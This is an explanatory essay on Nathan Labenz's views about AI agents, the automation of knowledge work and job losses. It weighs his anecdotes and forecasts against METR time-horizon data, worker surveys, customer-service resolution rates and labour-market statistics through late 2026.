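# Nathan Labenz on AI agents, the automation of work and economic disruption

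## Who is Nathan Labenz, and what has he seen of AI inside businesses?

Nathan Labenz is an American software entrepreneur who founded the video company Waymark and hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast of long interviews with people who build and study artificial intelligence. He calls himself an "AI scout". In *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2024), he described how running Waymark led him to study AI. The company sold small businesses a do-it-yourself tool for making video adverts, and around 2020 customers began telling him that the software was easy to use but they had run out of things to say. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write them a first draft, so he refocused the whole company on it. By 2024 a customer could enter a web address and a line or two of instructions and get back a finished thirty-second commercial in about thirty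 seconds. Making one had often taken an hour, and a professional voice-over added days of waiting and about a hundred dollars. A text-to-speech model now supplied the voice. Labenz says the business roughly doubled in 2023 while breaking even. He made his longtime chief operating officer chief executive and began to study AI full time.

He was also on the GPT-4 red team, which probed OpenAI's model for dangerous behaviour before its release. In 2026 he and Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who now builds AI products, started a live morning show, AI in the AM. Its website, AI:AM, describes Narayanan as the host who leans towards deployment and Labenz as the one who leans towards research, safety and the risks of rapid progress. Labenz has also done some advisory work for companies. He used to tell leaders that tracking how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes)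 their staff used was a fairly good approach, as long as they never told the staff, who could easily inflate the number.

### Agents and drop-in remote workers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents, which carry out a task from end to end, with conversational assistants. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Always Bet on the Models* in October 2025, Labenz described a slide he has that shows an agent in its simplest form, as a box around a language model and some tools. Someone gives the model a task. The model reasons a little and calls a tool, something happens in the outside world, the result comes back to the model, and the loop runs again.

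The model's freedom inside that loop varies a great deal. In September 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Professional Network for AI Agents, with Agent.ai Engineering Lead Andrei Oprisan*, Labenz described a spectrum from ordinary code with no model in it to a program that a user tells to make money on the internet and hopes will succeed. He thought many failures came from people not knowing where on this spectrum they should be. At the time, he felt confident in a design near the ordinary-code end, a sales assistant of about sixteen steps in which, as far as he knew, the model wrote an email but never chose which step to take next. Oprisan agreed, and expected highly prescribed workflows to remain the norm for another 6 to 24 months.

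A year later Andrew Lee, who runs the agent company Tasklet, was letting the model choose the steps as well. Labenz told him that he had always assumed a trade-off: laying out every step was tedious but made the system more reliable. Lee replied that a fixed workflow breaks when it meets an unforeseen error, while an agent can often find a way around it. He conceded that agents were still somewhat less reliable for most business uses, but expected better models to change that soon.

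A drop-in remote worker is a much more demanding idea. It means an AI system that could take over a remote employee's accounts and duties and do the job without the firm redesigning its work. The phrase comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected chatbots to become such workers through three improvements: context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) large enough to absorb what a new employee learns on joining, more computing time to reason through a problem, and full use of a computer. He then applied the idea to AI research itself. As *Situational Awareness Summarized* describes this step, a few more years of growth in computing capacity would let the laboratories run the equivalent of as many as 100 million people.

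Labenz uses the term "virtual employee" and does not seem to have adopted Aschenbrenner's phrase. He applied his term to Tasklet because a user can have an ongoing relationship with one agent, comment on its work and see the comments reflected in later runs. The closest he comes to Aschenbrenner's wording is a remark that a call centre might "just drop in" a system that answers the phones. The difference is substantive, since most of what he reports from businesses concerns firms that had to break down their work before an AI could do it.

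### What he has seen

Labenz's most striking case is an agent that audits documents. He described it to the investor Erik Torenberg in a September 2025 conversation, which he republished on The Cognitive Revolution as *Is AI Stalling Out?*. A company he had been "working a little bit with" reviews scanned pages and handwritten forms for government. It had just won a state-level contract to check about a million transactions a year with an auditing agent it had built. Labenz said the agent "just blew away the human workers that were doing the job before". He expected the state to still need a few people to supervise the system, handle odd cases and answer the phone, but said it might keep everyone on because it was unwilling to fire them.

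If the story is right, it is important, because messy handwritten paperwork is the sort of material that people used to think would protect clerical jobs. But very little of the story can be checked. Labenz withheld the company's name and the details of the work, and he gave no error rate for the agent or for the people. The contract was also new, so the million transactions were still to come, and whatever comparison the agent won must have involved fewer transactions, perhaps in a trial. His work with the company gives him a closer view than most commentators have, but also a reason to think well of the product.

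The evidence from Waymark is more modest and easier to assess. Labenz looked at the company's customer-support data and found that his staff usually replied in under two minutes, yet took about half an hour to resolve a ticket. He attributes the gap to waiting. Two minutes is long enough for the customer to turn to something else and not see the reply until, say, minute six. By the time the customer writes back, the support agent has moved on too. At that pace, five rounds take half an hour, although nobody has worked on the problem for more than a few minutes. An AI system replies at once, so the exchange ends before the customer turns to something else.

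He returned to the subject in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Babysitting the Machine*, after comparing the times when Fin, an AI support agent, handled Waymark's customers with the times when a person did. In many cases, customers were finished in a couple of minutes with Fin, against thirty or more with a person. The explanation is convincing because the AI only has to be quicker than Waymark's staff, not better at answering questions. But speed helps only with the tickets that the AI can resolve, and he gave no figure for what share of Waymark's tickets those are or how often a customer has to start again with a person.

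Labenz considers call centres the easy case. Elsewhere the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers use but nobody has written down, so models trained on text haven't learned it. His method for automating a job begins with sitting beside the people who do it and watching them work. When a worker treats two similar cases differently, the observer asks why and writes down the answer. Once there are enough answers, they can be used to build scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and division into steps that let a model handle a larger task. They can also be used to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of that job.

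His example of good scaffolding is Google's AI co-scientist. Google split the scientific method into parts, such as generating hypotheses, evaluating them, designing experiments and reviewing the literature, and then optimised a prompt for each part. Labenz thinks patient work of this kind could automate a large part of the economy even if the models never improved again. He called this "a real slog" but half wished for it, because society might be able to absorb change at that speed.

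A small failure in Labenz's own work shows why it matters to ask and to write things down. He has an agent that checks his calendar each day for new podcast bookings and drafts questions for the guest. It can read hundreds of his old outlines and search the web. For the June 2026 episode, it thoroughly researched the guest's career and her book but missed the new report that the interview was about, because one of her colleagues had emailed it to him. He estimated that 10 to 20% of the draft was usable. The agent did much better once he pointed out the omission. A human assistant would have known to ask what the interview was for, but people rarely think to write down that kind of knowledge.

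These are all anecdotes from someone well placed to hear success stories, told on a show partly funded by companies that make agents. Tasklet sponsors *The Cognitive Revolution*, Lee has been a guest three times, and Tasklet was among the sponsors of the episode that contains the document-audit case. Agent.ai paid for the 2024 episode with Oprisan. Labenz is open about this. He announced Lee's sponsorship at the start of their conversation and said he makes no compromises on content, and he described paid episodes as a way for companies he already finds interesting to jump the queue. There is no sign that he shades his views to please sponsors. It is more likely that the cases he hears about are skewed, because founders with working products have much more reason to come on the show than managers whose agent projects quietly failed.

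### Is leadership the bottleneck?

Labenz concludes from cases like these that the models can already do more than firms ask of them, and that firms often lack the leadership or the will to use them fully. He told Torenberg that when people put their minds to it and pick a task that matters, they can hand a large part of high-volume work to AI very reliably. More often, he said, the question is whether they are trying to get the most out of the tools and following best practice. He hedged this with a "maybe" and a "might", but it is important to his thinking. If managers are what holds automation back, it could speed up sharply without any new invention once enough of them decide to act.

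The best test of the claim so far is a survey that Labenz discussed on his own show in June 2026. His guest was Rebecca Hinds, who heads the Work AI Institute at Glean, a company that sells AI tools for searching and using a firm's internal information. Labenz said that people like him live in an "AI bubble" and that he wanted the conversation to ground him. The institute had surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half of them in the United States and a quarter each in Britain and Australia. Labenz said that 87% used AI, that 73% were more productive because of it, and that it saved 13 hours per week, but that only 13% said their organisation performed significantly better as a result.

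Two of those figures differ from the ones Glean published. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) gives the same 87% and 13%, but shows 75% of workers reporting higher productivity and about 11 hours saved. Hinds explained on air that the answers ranged from 10 to 14 hours depending on the wording, and that 11 was the figure for work that people had fully automated. The same workers spend 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", which means feeding the AI context, checking its output and cleaning up after it. Labenz subtracted that from 13 hours, found almost a full working day left over, and wondered whether AI had created a four-day week that nobody was ready to discuss. With 11 hours, the remainder is 4.6, or a little over half a day. All of these numbers are workers' own estimates.

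Glean's *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* gives a diagnosis close to his, calling the gap between use and results "a work-design problem" that more powerful models alone won't solve. In the organisations that Glean classes as transformative, 90% of workers say their employer treats AI as a chance to redesign work, against 54% elsewhere, and 84% say it formally rewards AI skills, against 48%. This gives Labenz some support, but it is weaker than it looks, because the same people rated both the management and the results, and workers who are happy with an employer will tend to rate it highly on everything. Hinds herself described related findings in the survey as correlations. Glean also sells a remedy for the lack of context that it identifies as a main cause.

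Other results fit his claim less well. Hinds reported that about 36% of AI sessions fail, meaning the worker has to start again or do major rework, and that 53% of workers say their AI tools can't reach important information they need. Better management could fix some of that, but the fixes take engineering work as well as will. She also didn't find that executives lacked will. She described firms under heavy pressure to adopt AI, with mandates from the top and rewards for usage alone, and employees who respond by using it for show. "Leadership" is therefore a rather better explanation than "will", because many of these managers badly want the gains but don't know how to get them.

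Labenz replied that models had become much better at finding context for themselves since Glean ran the survey in December 2025 and January 2026, and much of the botsitting consists of supplying that context. The 13% figure also leaves out anyone who saw only a modest improvement. The survey is limited, too, to people who use AI in jobs they still hold, and who say that it automates 27% of their output. With the document auditor, by contrast, a government buys the finished work from an outside company, and no employee has to change any habits. Resistance or confusion among a firm's own managers would do little to slow this kind of automation.

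## How close does he think agents are to doing a remote worker's job?

Labenz expects agents to take on much larger pieces of work soon, and his main evidence is a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where the best models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

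METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the horizon is measured. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo's forum post in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

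### The extrapolation

In his September 2025 conversation with Torenberg, Labenz extrapolated from GPT-5's two-hour time horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months for models released since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Labenz chose four months "just to be a little aggressive". At that rate, the horizon doubles three times a year, from two hours to 16 hours after one year and 128 hours after two.

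He described 16 hours as two days and 128 hours as two weeks. The first is correct for eight-hour days, but 128 hours is a little over three working weeks. Two working weeks is 80 hours, which would require a doubling only every four and a half months, so his spoken forecast was more cautious than the assumption behind it.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches about 6.6 hours after one year (2 × 2^(12/7)) and about 21.5 hours after two (2 × 2^(24/7)). An agent would still be short of a full working day in September 2026 and short of three working days in September 2027. The two doubling times give two-year answers that differ by a factor of six, and Labenz had no strong reason to prefer one of them. He told Torenberg that the scaling of AI models is "not a law of nature" and has only held so far. But GPT-5 had landed slightly above METR's trend line, so he saw no reason to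 expect a slowdown. He used a range of 2027 to 2030 for the arrival of very powerful AI, taking the early date from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the late one from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

He also made a common mistake with this chart. Replit, an online platform for building software with AI, had just said that its new agent could work for 200 minutes, and Labenz suggested this would be a new high point on the graph if true. He warned that Replit's scaffolding made the comparison inexact. The bigger problem is that 200 minutes is how long the agent runs, while METR measures how long the task takes a human. A slow agent can run for hours on a task that a person finishes in ten minutes.

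### Why success half the time could be enough

Labenz argued that an agent that failed at half of its assignments could still be very useful, though a human worker with the same record would soon lose the job. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a two-week task for "a couple hundred bucks", it is far cheaper than hiring someone, can start at once, and costs nothing when idle.

The arithmetic does hold in simple cases. Suppose a firm lets an agent try each task first and gives it to an employee if the agent fails, which happens half the time. The firm pays for the attempt and the check on every task, but for the employee on only half of them. If the employee's two weeks cost $5,000, the agent saves money as long as the attempt and the check together cost less than $2,500. At Labenz's price for an attempt, that leaves about $2,300 for checking.

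Much then depends on how easily someone can tell that the agent has failed. Errors are unusually easy to spot in software, as Labenz pointed out when explaining why AI companies have concentrated on it. A developer can run the code and see an error immediately. A market analysis or a set of accounts can look finished and still be wrong. An expert may need days to find the mistake, and if nobody finds it, the firm also bears the consequences.

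Repeating a failed attempt helps less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learns which tasks GPT-5 does reliably can get a success rate far above 50% by choosing what to delegate. That makes agents more valuable as tools, but a drop-in remote worker is supposed to handle the whole job without someone selecting suitable tasks for it.

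### Uneven reliability

Labenz often describes AI models' capabilities as jagged, meaning that a model does some hard tasks well and fails at some easy ones. In his favourite test of this, he photographs a game of tic-tac-toe in which one player has made a bad move that lets the other force a win, and asks the model whether either player can force a win. For years the models almost always replied that perfect play leads to a draw, which is true from the start of a game but not from the position in the picture. By September 2025, the newest models were getting it right only some of the time, although models from several companies had by then reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

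His experience with coding agents was similar. The second version of Replit's agent sometimes wrote dozens of files from one prompt and produced a working app, which he called "magical". At other times the app was broken, neither he nor the agent could explain why, and a long back-and-forth followed. The third version opened the app in a browser and tested it before delivering it. That should catch many failures that users would otherwise have to find, though only those visible on the screen.

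Labenz described a stranger failure in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AMA Part 1*. He had been building a travel-planning app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It misunderstood a request and created a second database, so parts of the app stopped working as expected. When he asked which database was in use, it gave the wrong answer. He thinks it searched where it expected to find the answer and stopped there. He pasted the entire code into a fresh conversation with Claude, which answered correctly. The repair took five or six prompts. He said that a year earlier this kind of mess ended projects, and that no human developer would have made it.

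### METR's study of developers

METR also produced the result that sceptics of coding agents quoted most in 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, is a study of 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

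Labenz told Torenberg that he thought the result was real, and that what interested him most was the developers' misjudgement of their own speed. He suspected that they lost some of the time to distraction, because he often starts an agent, scrolls through social media and comes back long after it has finished. But he objected to generalising from the study. The models were already a couple of releases old. The projects had high standards and were so large that they strained the models' context windows. The developers also knew the code much better than the AI did. Many of them were new to Cursor, since METR's staff had to remind people to point it to the relevant file, which Labenz thinks users should learn in their first hour.

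The objection about old models has held up best. The objection about inexperience is partly right, because fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, though nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. His point about large, familiar projects is a good reason not to apply the result to someone building a small app from scratch, as he usually does. But it also weakens the case that AI could be a drop-in worker. Experienced employees mostly do work they know well, to standards that nobody has fully written down, and an AI that replaced one of them would face the same conditions that made Cursor least helpful.

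METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives data from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back some tasks rather than risk having to work without AI.

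METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published at the end of November 2026, avoids this difficulty by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't estimate the gain over working without AI. Still, it suggests that the early-2025 slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. Both METR experiments measured skilled people working with AI, however, and a drop-in AI worker would have to do the job without their help.

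### "Software AGI"

In the January 2026 episode, Labenz gave his clearest answer about how far agents had come. A listener had asked whether Claude Opus 4.5, the model Labenz was using in Claude Code, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do virtually any intellectual work a person can. Many people online had been saying so over the holidays. Labenz had just built three small apps in three to five working days, and the excitement puzzled him. He said the model was clearly better but didn't feel categorically different from what he had used before. He acknowledged that professional developers might be noticing something he wasn't skilled enough to see.

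He then turned to GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks set by other experts. In software engineering, the experts preferred the newest models' work in a clear majority of cases. They still overwhelmingly preferred the human's work in video editing, which matched his own experience of trying to get AI to cut clips from his podcast. His verdict was "software AGI, I think, but maybe not full AGI", and he thought full AGI might take "just a little bit longer".

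The label is too generous even for software. GDPval compares finished work on separate tasks, but an employee also has to keep track of a project over time. An employer would worry about a developer who accidentally created a second database and then couldn't say which one was live. His podcast-preparation agent produced a mostly unusable draft, which shows a similar gap outside software.

### How his expectations compare with late 2026

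On METR's measure, progress has been faster than even Labenz's aggressive case. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* is the source of those figures, and its author had recently guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them.

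On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version of its test with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The reported figure of about 40 hours is higher than the 23 or so that Labenz's four-month doubling time would have given fourteen months after he spoke, and the 8 that the seven-month doubling time would have given.

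The pace of that growth is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that carries over to the new tasks, a horizon measured at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look like equal steps on the chart.

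Labenz was right about task length, and if anything too cautious, but his next step was weaker. He told Torenberg that horizons of two weeks would suggest "a huge amount of automation in, in all kinds of different places", and METR itself gives reasons for doubting that. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score the result. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of an employee with tacit knowledge of the project. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people. When METR included work that needs judgement in its November update, the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

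Data from inside the AI companies also point to a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam's ratios imply that on this real work, at 80% success, the horizon was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Projections for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. He derived the projections from a general index of AI capability, so they are not METR's own measurements, and 80% is a stricter standard than the one Labenz used. Some of the tasks staff gave the models may also have been impossible. These problems could shrink the gap considerably, but would have to be very large to close it.

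The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can do remote work. It gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a rise due partly to better scaffolding. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

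A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is very fast, and it includes the kind of visual work where Labenz had found the models weakest. It supports his general expectation better than METR's chart does, because clients paid for these jobs, which cover many fields besides software. But GPT-6 Astra's score is a reason for caution, because the model can handle a week-long software task half the time yet matched the professional on only about a fifth of the projects. Freelance projects also leave out much of what a remote employee does. A freelancer works from a brief and delivers a file, while an employee also has to find out what is needed, remember last month's decisions and notice when a request no longer makes sense.

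Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, came closer to those conditions by using its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. But when graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch is a single research organisation with demanding standards, and an office that processes routine claims might accept less.

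For a drop-in worker, though, the kind of mistakes an agent makes matters more than its average performance. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by humans. Labenz's case for agents that succeed half the time depends on someone recognising the failures cheaply. An agent that overrates its own work can't do that reliably, so the firm still has to pay someone who knows the job well enough to check the agent's work.

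## Which jobs does he expect to go, and how soon?

Labenz thinks job losses depend on both how much of the work AI can do and the elasticity of demand, which is how much more of a service people buy when it becomes cheaper or faster. If AI takes over half of a team's work, the whole team stays busy if customers then want twice as much, but the employer needs fewer people if they want only a little more. He thinks demand could grow fast enough to make up for what AI takes over in software, at least for a while, but not in customer service or accounting.

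### Customer service

He made this argument to Torenberg in September 2025, using the example of Fin, the support agent made by the software company Intercom. Fin was then resolving about 65% of incoming tickets, so a company would need about three times as many tickets to keep its staff busy. Labenz thought that better and faster answers might encourage customers to ask somewhat more often, but not three times as often. At 90%, the company would need ten times as many tickets, which he found "really hard to imagine".

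Suppose a team used to handle N tickets and AI now resolves a share r of incoming tickets. People handle the remaining 1 − r, so they have N tickets again only if the total rises to N/(1 − r). That is 2.2 times the old volume when AI resolves 55%, 2.9 times at 65% and 10 times at 90%. Each extra percentage point matters more as the share rises. Going from 80% to 90% halves the work left for people, as does going from zero to 50%.

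This assumes that the tickets AI resolves take up no staff time, that the remaining tickets take no longer than average, and that the team was keeping up with its work before. The second assumption is probably wrong, because AI tends to resolve the easy tickets first. If the remaining tickets take twice as long as the old average, volume has to grow to only 1.4 times its original level at a 65% resolution rate, and to 5 times at 90%. A better value for r would be the share of staff time that AI saves, which companies rarely publish.

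The third assumption is doubtful too. In October 2025, Labenz interviewed two of Intercom's leaders for The Cognitive Revolution episode *The Customer Service Revolution*. He reported that most support teams are "underwater", so Intercom's AI agent, Fin, was starting to affect hiring plans but generally not causing layoffs. However, a backlog protects jobs only up to a point. A team with 50% more work than it can handle stays fully busy until AI resolves a third of the tickets. If AI resolves 65%, the team needs only about half its people.

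Labenz told Torenberg that Fin's resolution rate had been 55% three or four months earlier, which would mean a gain of about three points a month. His introduction to the Intercom episode describes a slower rise of one point a month for 30 months, which fits the later figures better. Intercom reported an average of 67% in early 2026 and said Fin was handling more complex queries. Salesforce (2026), which completed its purchase of Intercom that September, reports 76%. At that rate, query volume would have to be 4.2 times as high to leave human agents as many queries as they would have without Fin. If the rate rose one point a month, it would reach 90% in late 2027. All of these figures come from the seller, which introduced a 99-cent charge per resolution and so has a reason to count generously.

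Labenz cited two companies as early signs of job losses. One was the payments company Klarna, which announced large savings from AI customer service in February 2024. He recalled that Klarna said it had cut 700 full-time jobs, but was "a little cagey" and also seemed to say that nobody had been laid off. When people later reported that Klarna was backtracking because it would keep some human agents, he thought they were overreacting. Some customers insist on a person, and he could imagine companies charging extra for one. His reading is sensible, since a firm can keep some human agents and still need far fewer than before.

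His other example was Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, had said that it cut staff because AI agents now respond to every sales lead. This is weaker evidence because the agents may partly be doing new work. If many leads used to go unanswered, the number of leads the agents answer doesn't show how many people they replaced.

### Accounting, driving and software

Accounting is his main example of a service that people won't buy more of. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AMA Part 2* (2026), recorded that January, he said he didn't want to buy much more accounting than the law required. He therefore expects AI to replace accountants outright once it can do the job. Dentistry was his extreme case, because he would like none at all and wouldn't buy more even at 1% of the price. He thought people might want somewhat more medical care, so cheaper care could create some extra work.

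This is a good way to think about the question, but Labenz's evidence on accounting is mostly his own reluctance to pay for it. A small-business owner who wants his taxes done is a different customer from a corporation that also buys advice on acquisitions. Labenz acknowledged that some people might want more accounting than they can afford.

Driving is different because a driverless taxi needs no driver for any part of the trip, so people could take ten times as many rides without creating any driving jobs. Labenz says about 4 million of the 150 million workers in the United States, a little under 3%, are professional drivers. In September 2025 he expected them to lose work more slowly than call-centre staff, since companies have to build the vehicles first. By January he thought the remaining obstacles were increasingly human, such as city councils and unions.

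That view was too simple. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November, after several drove into a construction closure. The company still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, so driverless taxis are a real business. But the regulator was responding to a fault in the driving, and many of the 4 million drivers operate lorries and delivery vans, which a taxi service doesn't replace.

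Labenz is least sure about software. He thinks companies might want 10 or even 100 times as much of it, which could keep developers employed for a surprisingly long time. Yet when Torenberg asked whether there would be more or fewer engineers in five years, he said "I tend to think less". The two views are compatible, because tenfold demand would keep every developer busy only until AI did 90% of the work, and hundredfold demand only until it did 99%. After that, the number of developers would fall even if demand stayed high.

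He expects the losses to be very uneven. He said that in three to five years AI might still be unable to replace the best engineers, but it would build routine web and mobile apps faster, more cheaply and probably better than an average developer. He was paying about $40 a month for Cursor and said he would probably pay $400 for something better. Even $4,000 a month would be much less than an engineer's salary. By January 2026 he preferred Claude Code to an entry-level developer, and said that hiring a new computer science graduate would be hard to justify that year on purely economic grounds.

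### His dated forecasts

Labenz has been discussing AI and jobs in public since at least May 2023, when he gave an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on How AI Will Transform the Economy* (2023). About twenty minutes of it are on employment and life without jobs. His later forecasts are easier to compare with events:

| When he made it | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | "50% of jobs", as Torenberg recalled a year later | None given |
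| September 2025 | People could automate 50 to 80% of work even if AI progress stopped | 2030 to 2035 |
| September 2025 | Fewer software engineers | 2030 |
| October 2025 | Effects on the labour market will be "undeniable" | 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026 | "Pretty serious disruption" is possible unless politics prevents it | The next couple of years |

Nobody can test the first of these, because Torenberg was quoting from memory and gave no date by which the jobs would go, and Labenz neither confirmed nor corrected the figure.

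Labenz made the January forecast in reply to a listener, who had suggested that AI would disrupt customer support, marketing and some software work within three years, and accounting, law and parts of medicine in three to ten. Labenz said he "would take the under", meaning he expected it sooner. He also thought the disruption had already begun in 2022, with copywriting and voice-overs. Waymark's customers began choosing AI voices over professional ones while the AI was still clearly worse, because it was instant and free. By 2026 the company sold almost no human voice-over work.

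In the same answer he pictured the workforce as a pyramid with entry-level staff at the bottom. He guessed that current AI could reach halfway up, which he took to be about 80% of the total. That figure is roughly right as geometry, since the lower half of a triangle has 75% of its area and the lower half of a solid pyramid has 87.5% of its volume. But it doesn't measure how many people hold such jobs or how many of them AI could replace.

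Labenz's forecast of 50 to 80% refers to work, not jobs. He has some support for the idea that automation could continue even if AI progress stopped. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, told him that GPT-4 was already intelligent enough for most customer service. Reid said newer models had added only a few of the more than 30 points Fin had gained since its launch, and most of the rest came from better retrieval, prompts and workflows.

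The number of jobs lost also depends on how fast output grows and how much new work people find. If AI took over half of today's work in ten years, everyone could keep working the same hours only if output doubled or people found new kinds of work that AI couldn't do. Doubling output in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. If AI took over 80% of the work, the required growth would be about 17% a year. The American economy normally grows by 2 or 3% a year. So if Labenz is right about how much work AI will take over, growth will be far above normal, new human work will appear on a huge scale, or people will work much less.

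### The labour market in 2026

None of this was visible in overall employment by the end of 2026. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0%, although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.14% of the workforce in total. The bank also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs above trend. Its layoff count is an uncertain measure of AI's effect on jobs, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because the count omits jobs that companies never fill.

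Call centres are a better test, since Labenz expected change there to be fast. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, which supports his view of the direction but not the speed. The fall is far smaller than the drop of about three quarters in human work that would follow if every call centre got Fin's results and volume stayed the same. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) that the Philippine industry grew by about 60,000 workers in 2025, by its association's count.

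The evidence on young workers fits his forecasts best. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mainly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

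The pattern remains when the economists leave out technology firms and computing jobs. But it weakens when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI, so they call their findings descriptive rather than causal. AI probably explains part of the divergence, but the 19% figure doesn't measure its effect.

The evidence on software hiring is mixed. Platformer's *The best argument I've heard for why AI won't take your job*, published in May 2026, reports nearly 46,000 layoffs across the technology industry in March. Yet openings for software engineers were at a three-year high, and Amazon planned to hire about as many engineering interns as in recent years. The openings are consistent with Labenz's view that demand for software will protect many developers for now. Amazon's plan to hire interns is a small counterexample to his claim about graduates.

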